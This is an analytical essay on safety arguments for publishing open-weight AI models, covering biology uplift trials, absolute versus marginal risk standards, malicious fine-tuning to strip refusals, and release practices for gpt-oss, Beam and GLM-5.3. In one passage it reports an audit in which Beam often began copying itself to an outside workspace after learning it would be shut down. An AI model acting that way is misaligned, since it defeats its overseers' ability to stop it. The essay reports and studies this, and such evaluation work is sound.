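A convincing negative trial would have to use the version of the model that an attacker would use. None of the trials above reports doing so. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers turned off, but those are separate filters, and turning them off does not remove refusals learned in training. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place, though 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted. In its account of the exercise, Reflection describes Beam only as a pre-launch checkpoint and does not mention removing its refusals or training it in biology. OpenAI came closer in a 2024 planning trial by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, but it had not trained that version to be better at biology.

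OpenAI tested its maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss on questions, without giving it to novices in a laboratory. Active Site ran a laboratory trial with novices but did not fine-tune the models. To support an inability claim properly, a developer would need to give novices a maliciously fine-tuned model in a laboratory and teach them how to get the most from it.

The trial would also have to be much larger. In the Hong trial, 6.6% of people succeeded with no AI, so a developer has to show that the model raises the success rate by less than a margin fixed in advance, rather than that nobody can do the work. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the true success rate is 6.6% in both groups. For an 80% chance of ruling out a larger uplift with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. Easier tasks could produce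 more successes, but they would be less like the real project.

Undermining an inability argument can take much less evidence than supporting one. If five of ten novices carried out a task with the model and none of ten did without it, the developer would have a serious defeater, even though the estimate of uplift would be very rough. It would also count heavily against the argument if one novice repeatedly failed without the model, then completed the whole sequence with a fine-tuned model's guidance.

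High scores on written tests are weaker evidence against a safety case. They don't prove that a model can enable harm, but they mean developers can no longer argue, as they once did, that the model knows less than the experts an attacker would otherwise need. Once a model passes its proxy tasks, the developer needs evidence about the later steps in causing harm.

### Practical barriers and the burden of proof

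Many biologists think that written tests exaggerate the danger. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Much of the skill is working out why an experiment failed and fixing it, which people learn mainly in the lab. These barriers would remain even if every safeguard failed, because they are facts about biology and don't depend on the model's refusals. A developer may therefore legitimately count them in an inability case.

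The Hong trial strengthened this view. Before its results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

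The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to roughly double the real-world risk. These are only opinions, but they are among the few attempts to estimate how laboratory success translates into harm.

Others think that high test scores should shift the burden of proof to the developer. Righetti argues that until recently, companies could point to tests on which their models did worse than experts, but that this no longer works because the models now beat experts on most of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Righetti accepts that the trial showed current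 risk to be lower than most experts had thought. But he says that trials may underestimate models whose users are still learning, and that many threats, such as teams of experts working on new weapons, need different trials that will be harder to run. Practical barriers also protect less against trained people, who have already overcome some of them.

The disagreement matters less for a hosted model. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, since a company that finds a problem can tighten its safeguards. He says this approach does not work for releases that cannot be rolled back.

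The case for shifting the burden seems stronger for such releases. The evidence for practical barriers comes from novices using unmodified models from mid-2025, and even for them it doesn't rule out a twofold uplift. A developer whose model beats experts on written tests could host it first and run a laboratory trial with its own fine-tuned version before publishing the weights. If it publishes without a trial, it can still argue that practical barriers are high or that rival models are just as capable, but it has not shown that its model is unable to help someone cause harm.

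## How developers have justified releasing fine-tunable models

A developer whose model does well on written tests of dangerous knowledge can still defend publishing the weights in two ways. It can argue that the model could not enable severe harm, perhaps because the practical barriers are too high, or that publication would change little because attackers already have something as good. Developers have relied on both arguments since 2025, and the two can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

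### Absolute inability and marginal risk

Under a standard of absolute inability, every version of the model that a realistic attacker could make must score below the danger threshold *T*. A standard of marginal risk compares two futures instead:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

Nobody can measure expected harm directly, so developers compare test scores. They check whether their own model scores more than slightly above the best model that attackers can already use.

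Suppose *T* is 30%. A model that scores 20% passes the absolute standard, even if the best existing model scores only 5%. A model that scores 45% fails, even if attackers can already download one that scores 44%.

The main advantage of the absolute standard is that it still works when many developers follow it. If each of them publishes only models that score below 30%, no published model will reach 30%. Developers don't need to test their rivals' models, and they can't use another company's careless release to justify their own. The standard also suits publishing a model because nobody can reverse that decision.

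The marginal standard describes more accurately what a single release decision changes, because withholding a model prevents little misuse if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The absolute standard also leaves out the drawbacks of withholding a model. Tse and colleagues point out that published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, let organisations process sensitive data on their own premises, and help people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Casper and colleagues add that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power.

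The marginal standard therefore seems better for predicting the effect of one release, while the absolute standard seems better as a rule for a whole industry. But a marginal claim needs more evidence than it may appear to, because the developer has to know how capable the rival model becomes after an attacker fine-tunes it, and whether the attacker could obtain it and keep using it. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

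### gpt-oss and OpenAI's two arguments

OpenAI used both standards, inability and marginal harm, when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues explain that the company gave marginal harm more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene afterwards. On inability, OpenAI argued that even the maliciously fine-tuned version generally scored below o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. On marginal harm, it argued that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

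The comparison with o3 also supported the marginal argument. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a generous estimate of what attackers could get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If gpt-oss could not beat that version, an attacker able to manipulate o3 in these ways would gain little from gpt-oss.

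This reasoning makes the release look somewhat safer than it was, because OpenAI can cut off an attacker's access to o3 at any time but not to gpt-oss. Two models with the same score can therefore give an attacker different amounts of help over several months. The open-weight rivals were a better baseline in this respect, because OpenAI could not withdraw them either, but OpenAI did not give them the same malicious fine-tuning before comparing them.

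Wallace and colleagues say that their results, alongside other evidence, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They did not present their paper as OpenAI's final judgement of the risk, but it tests the claim that matters for a fine-tunable model because it measures what attackers could turn gpt-oss into.

### Beam and the "Limited" rating

Reflection justified releasing Beam in 2026 almost entirely on the basis of marginal risk. Under its own Open Safety Framework, it rated Beam "Limited" in all four areas the framework covers: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a model as "Limited" in an area if, compared with similar open-weight models, it neither materially shifts the balance between attackers and defenders nor materially expands the threats.

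The framework also has a "Critical" rating, which in cyber offence applies to a model that makes a decisive contribution to a catastrophic attack on infrastructure or gives attackers a significant general advantage. The model qualifies only if no published open model or poorly protected frontier model could already have made the same contribution. The definition therefore measures what a release changes more than how dangerous the model is. Taken literally, it means that once one open model can enable a catastrophic attack, an equally capable successor cannot be "Critical".

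The table summarises the main evidence for each rating.

| Area | Main evidence | Reflection's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Question tests, agent tasks, refusal tests and the 20-person planning trial | Beam is within the range of existing open models |
| Chemical weapons | 62.4% on 408 multiple-choice questions, where the models tested scored between 58.6% and 78.2% | Beam knows about as much as other open models |
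| Cyber offence | 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, of which the two best models solved 31 | Beam is in line with comparable open models |
| Loss of control | Tests of whether people can monitor and evaluate the model, and 320 automated audits of its behaviour | Beam does not materially weaken human control |

Reflection got none of these results from a version of Beam fine-tuned to remove refusals or add dangerous abilities. It did measure refusals in two compressed versions, which store the model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. They refused or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the full-precision model. Reflection also tested Beam with web search and ten hostile instructions of the kind that a company building a product on the model might write. The outside tests it lists cover areas such as prompt injection, cheating on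 tasks and cyber capability, but it describes none as a test of a fine-tuned version.

The omission matters more in some areas than in others. In the chemistry test, Reflection scored the answer letter to which Beam assigned the highest probability, so refusals could not lower the score. The result is a reasonable measure of Beam's existing chemistry knowledge, but it doesn't measure what an attacker could add through fine-tuning.

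On cyber offence, Reflection says it kept collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack methods out of the training data. Fine-tuning could put such material back. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, roughly half of the 21 medium ones, and not the single expert one. These results don't show how far extra training would raise its score. Reflection also acknowledges that it tested Beam with general-purpose supporting software, and that software designed for hacking could raise the score significantly.

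The loss-of-control audits mostly measured Beam's willingness to weaken human control. An automated auditor placed Beam in situations where it could do so and recorded how often it did. In one scenario, Beam often began copying itself to an outside workspace after learning that it would be shut down before it could finish a job. Fine-tuning could make such behaviour more or less common, so the results apply only to the released version. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk.

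A developer making a marginal-risk claim about a fine-tunable model should compare it with its rivals after fine-tuning them all. Even if Reflection tested every model in the same way, its comparison would be enough only if fine-tuning improved them all equally. Beam refuses more biology requests than most of its rivals do, and its training data may have included less attack material, so it could gain more than they would from fine-tuning that removes refusals and adds the missing knowledge.

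Models with equal scores can also differ in how much they cost to run. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. Suppose two models each solve a task on 10% of attempts, and an attacker's budget buys 10 attempts with one model or 30 with the other. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 65% with the first model and 96% with the second. But in biology, Reflection gave every model three attempts, regardless of cost. On one of the agent tasks, Beam ranked eleventh out of 13 by its average score but fifth by its best attempt, so extra attempts seem to help it more than they help most of the other models.

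Beam has about 501 billion weights, and a model of that size needs expensive hardware even if it runs efficiently. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes money and skill.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people would misuse its abilities. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write, describe the sequence. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave access to more people and offered the model as a hosted service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

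This was a change for Z.AI. In the documentation of GLM-4.5, an earlier model, Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment or any of the other four kinds of safeguard they looked for.

Staged release gives a developer several chances to stop. It can also give defenders a head start, which may reduce the harm even if the developer always intended to publish. Suppose security partners use a new model for six weeks to search widely used software for weaknesses, and companies fix half of those it finds. When attackers get the weights, they will find only half as many weaknesses to exploit. A six-week head start would help less in biology, where new defences such as vaccines usually take much longer to develop.

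Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering fine-tuning during the hosted stage would probably not want to restrict the training data much, since the purpose would be to observe realistic misuse. They add that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But an attacker who expects the weights to be released in two months might wait and train the model in private, so seeing little misuse during the hosted stage is weak evidence that nobody intends to misuse the model.

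Researchers have proposed options between hosting a model and publishing it in full. In a split deployment, users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers, so it can still withdraw access. The two parts must communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. Another idea is to make a model run only on approved hardware, but Casper and colleagues doubt that this would be practical for less wealthy developers.

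Staging determines when a developer publishes, not whether it should, so the last stage still needs an argument based on inability or marginal risk. Tse and colleagues do not say which argument Z.AI used, what result would have stopped it from publishing, or whether the security partners fine-tuned the model. Outsiders can see that Z.AI took more precautions, but without that information they cannot judge whether the evidence justified publishing the model.

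### Which developers report testing modified models

To learn how common tests like OpenAI's are, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) of ten open-weight model families released in 2025. They took the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face. The table shows how much each developer wrote about selecting training data for safety and about testing the model after tampering, such as malicious fine-tuning.

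| Model | Developer | Selecting training data for safety | Tests after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
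| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and the survey stops in October 2025. Some of these models are small enough that their developers may have seen no need for worst-case tests. Still, the survey shows that the most popular developers did not normally publish such tests.

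A larger survey suggests that a model card may reveal little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75% of the 500 included specific information about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content. They did not include how the developer had tested the model, what had gone wrong, or under what kinds of attack its safeguards had failed. The amount of documentation depended on the developer and was almost unrelated to a model's popularity.

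This is a particular problem for marginal arguments. To show that its model adds little risk beyond a rival's model, a developer needs to know the rival model's worst case. It usually can't look this up, so it has to fine-tune the rival's model itself or ask outsiders to do so. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers also discourage outside safety tests, by using restrictive legal terms or by not consistently promising to take no action against good-faith researchers.

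A marginal argument may also repeat mistakes from earlier releases. Suppose Company A publishes a model without testing what attackers could turn it into. Company B shows that its own model is no more dangerous than Company A's and publishes it, and then Company C does the same with Company B's model as its baseline. Each comparison could be correct even if all three models are dangerous, because no company measured the absolute risk.

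### How small increases add up

Even if every comparison is correct, a series of small gains can add up to a large increase. If the best open model scores 20% and each new release may beat the best existing one by up to 3 points, the tenth release can score 50% without any developer breaking the rule.

Two other rules would stop the increase earlier:

| Rule | Releases allowed | Highest published score |
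|---|---|---|
| At most 3 points above the best open model at the time | All ten | 50% |
| At most 9 points above a baseline fixed at 20% | The first three | 29% |
| Below an absolute threshold of 40% | The first six | 38% |

In practice, progress is uneven. In Reflection's chemistry test, GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, only slightly more than the 77.5% scored by its predecessor, GLM-5.2. On one of the biology tests, GLM-5.2 still had the highest score of all 13 models. Because successive releases can stall for a while in one area while improving in another, a developer has to track the trend in each area separately.

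Small tests make the problem worse because they cannot detect small improvements. If two models each solve about half of 50 challenges, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 20 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to solve the same challenges. By a standard approximation, reliably detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 4,400 challenges per model. If ten developers in turn each released a model 3 points better than the last, each could honestly report no significant improvement, even though the true score would have risen by 30 points in total. As in the human trials, a developer should therefore have to show that any increase is smaller than a stated amount.

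Supporters of open release can reply that defences also improve. Tse and colleagues note that published weights let defenders inspect and adapt models, run them on their own computers, and respond to attacks without depending on a few closed providers. If better defences cancel 2 of the 3 points that each release adds, ten releases raise the risk by 10 points instead of 30. If defences improve faster than the models, the risk may fall.

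The strength of this reply depends on the area and on how quickly defenders respond. Defensive benefits are most plausible in cybersecurity, because the ability to find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and the people who fix those weaknesses. Even there, an attacker may start using a new model within days, while a hospital may take months to install a fix. Better protection in one area also leaves other areas no safer. Tse and colleagues accept that open release reduces the net risk only if defences improve faster than the models' abilities and attackers' access to the models grow.

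They also warn that small increases can compound even if each release looks acceptable, and recommend that developers regularly check whether the total change calls for a different threshold. In the example above, the industry could fix the baseline at 20% for a year, then raise it only if there was evidence that defences had improved. The existence of new models would not be a sufficient reason, since the review would then approve any increase that had already happened.

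A review by one developer has a limited effect, because if that developer stops at 29% and its rivals continue to 50%, attackers will use the rivals' models. The cautious developer could then truthfully say that publishing its own model would add nothing. So a fixed baseline works only if the main developers share it or a regulator imposes it. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel on AI has urgently called for shared risk thresholds, but that none specific to open-weight models exist yet.

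### Lower thresholds and three risk zones

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI combines parts of both standards. It keeps absolute limits, called red lines, and earlier warning levels, called yellow lines. The limits may need to be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Tse and colleagues say a release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can withstand. Three considerations determine how much risk a release creates. The deployment environment is where and how people run the model, the threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm with it, and the enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, the enabling capability includes whatever a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. A fourth consideration, societal resilience, is how much of the risk a society can withstand.

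Suppose a developer considers a closed model too dangerous at a score of 40%. It might set the limit for an open model at 30%, because more people could misuse it and nobody could monitor how they used it. If companies that sell custom DNA later had to screen every order for dangerous sequences, the developer might raise the open limit to 35%. The same model could therefore be unacceptable under the framework in one year and acceptable in another.

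This flexibility makes sense, but the framework gives no formula for it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four factors together. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had raised its limit because defences had improved or because its new model had exceeded the old limit. Sharing each change before testing the model, as METR suggests, would reduce this problem.

The judgement places a model in one of three zones:

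| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, both for the model and for modified versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protection | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or hosts the model while it considers publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line in an area such as biology or cybersecurity | Suspends or postpones the release |

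The yellow zone is the most difficult for open-weight models. With a closed model, a developer could respond to a yellow-zone risk by checking customers' identities and filtering their requests. The developer can do neither once the weights are public, so a yellow rating amounts to a decision not to publish the full weights yet. If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, it can only ask others for help, such as the websites that distribute the model.

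The green zone requires evidence about modified versions, which Reflection's tests of Beam do not provide. Beam might well qualify, but Reflection would have to fine-tune it to find out. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss do address this requirement for biology and cybersecurity. The red zone differs sharply from Reflection's "Critical" rating because Tse and colleagues call for a suspension whenever a model crosses a red line, apparently even if rival models have already crossed it.

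### When developers can no longer claim inability

OpenAI no longer argues that its leading models lack dangerous capabilities. It has treated them as "High" capability in biology since July 2025, starting with ChatGPT agent, and by July 2026 it was treating GPT-5.6 as "High" in cybersecurity too. It can still offer them because its safety argument now relies on refusals, monitoring and control over access.

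That argument would be much weaker if customers could fine-tune the models, but they generally can't on the public services described at the start. OpenAI's main fine-tunable models in 2026, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both date from April 2025, three months before ChatGPT agent. These limits have largely kept outsiders from fine-tuning closed models whose developers no longer claim that they lack dangerous capabilities. People who want to fine-tune a model close to the frontier increasingly have to use an open-weight one.

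Open-weight models may soon reach the same thresholds, if they haven't already. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap applied to biology, an open model would have matched ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026. If it also applied to cybersecurity, an open model would match GPT-5.6 between January and July 2027.

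These dates are rough. The estimates behind them are old, and the gap may have changed since. They also measure general ability, which may not advance at the same rate as dangerous skills. The gap also depends on the test. Fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's question sets only four months after o3's release, but it did not match o3 on longer tasks. Finally, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" only as a precaution, so a model that matches it may not be dangerous.

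Reflection's rating does not show whether Beam has reached this level. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, while Reflection asks whether Beam adds anything to the open models of 2026. The same model could be "High" by OpenAI's definition and "Limited" by Reflection's, even if both companies agreed about what it can do. Reflection mentions practical barriers to misuse, but it considers them as part of judging what Beam adds to existing models and does not claim that Beam is below an absolute threshold.

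To find out whether its model is "High", a developer would have to fine-tune it and measure it against a fixed threshold as well as against rival models. If it were "High", the developer would have to keep the weights private or openly argue that one more dangerous model would make little difference.
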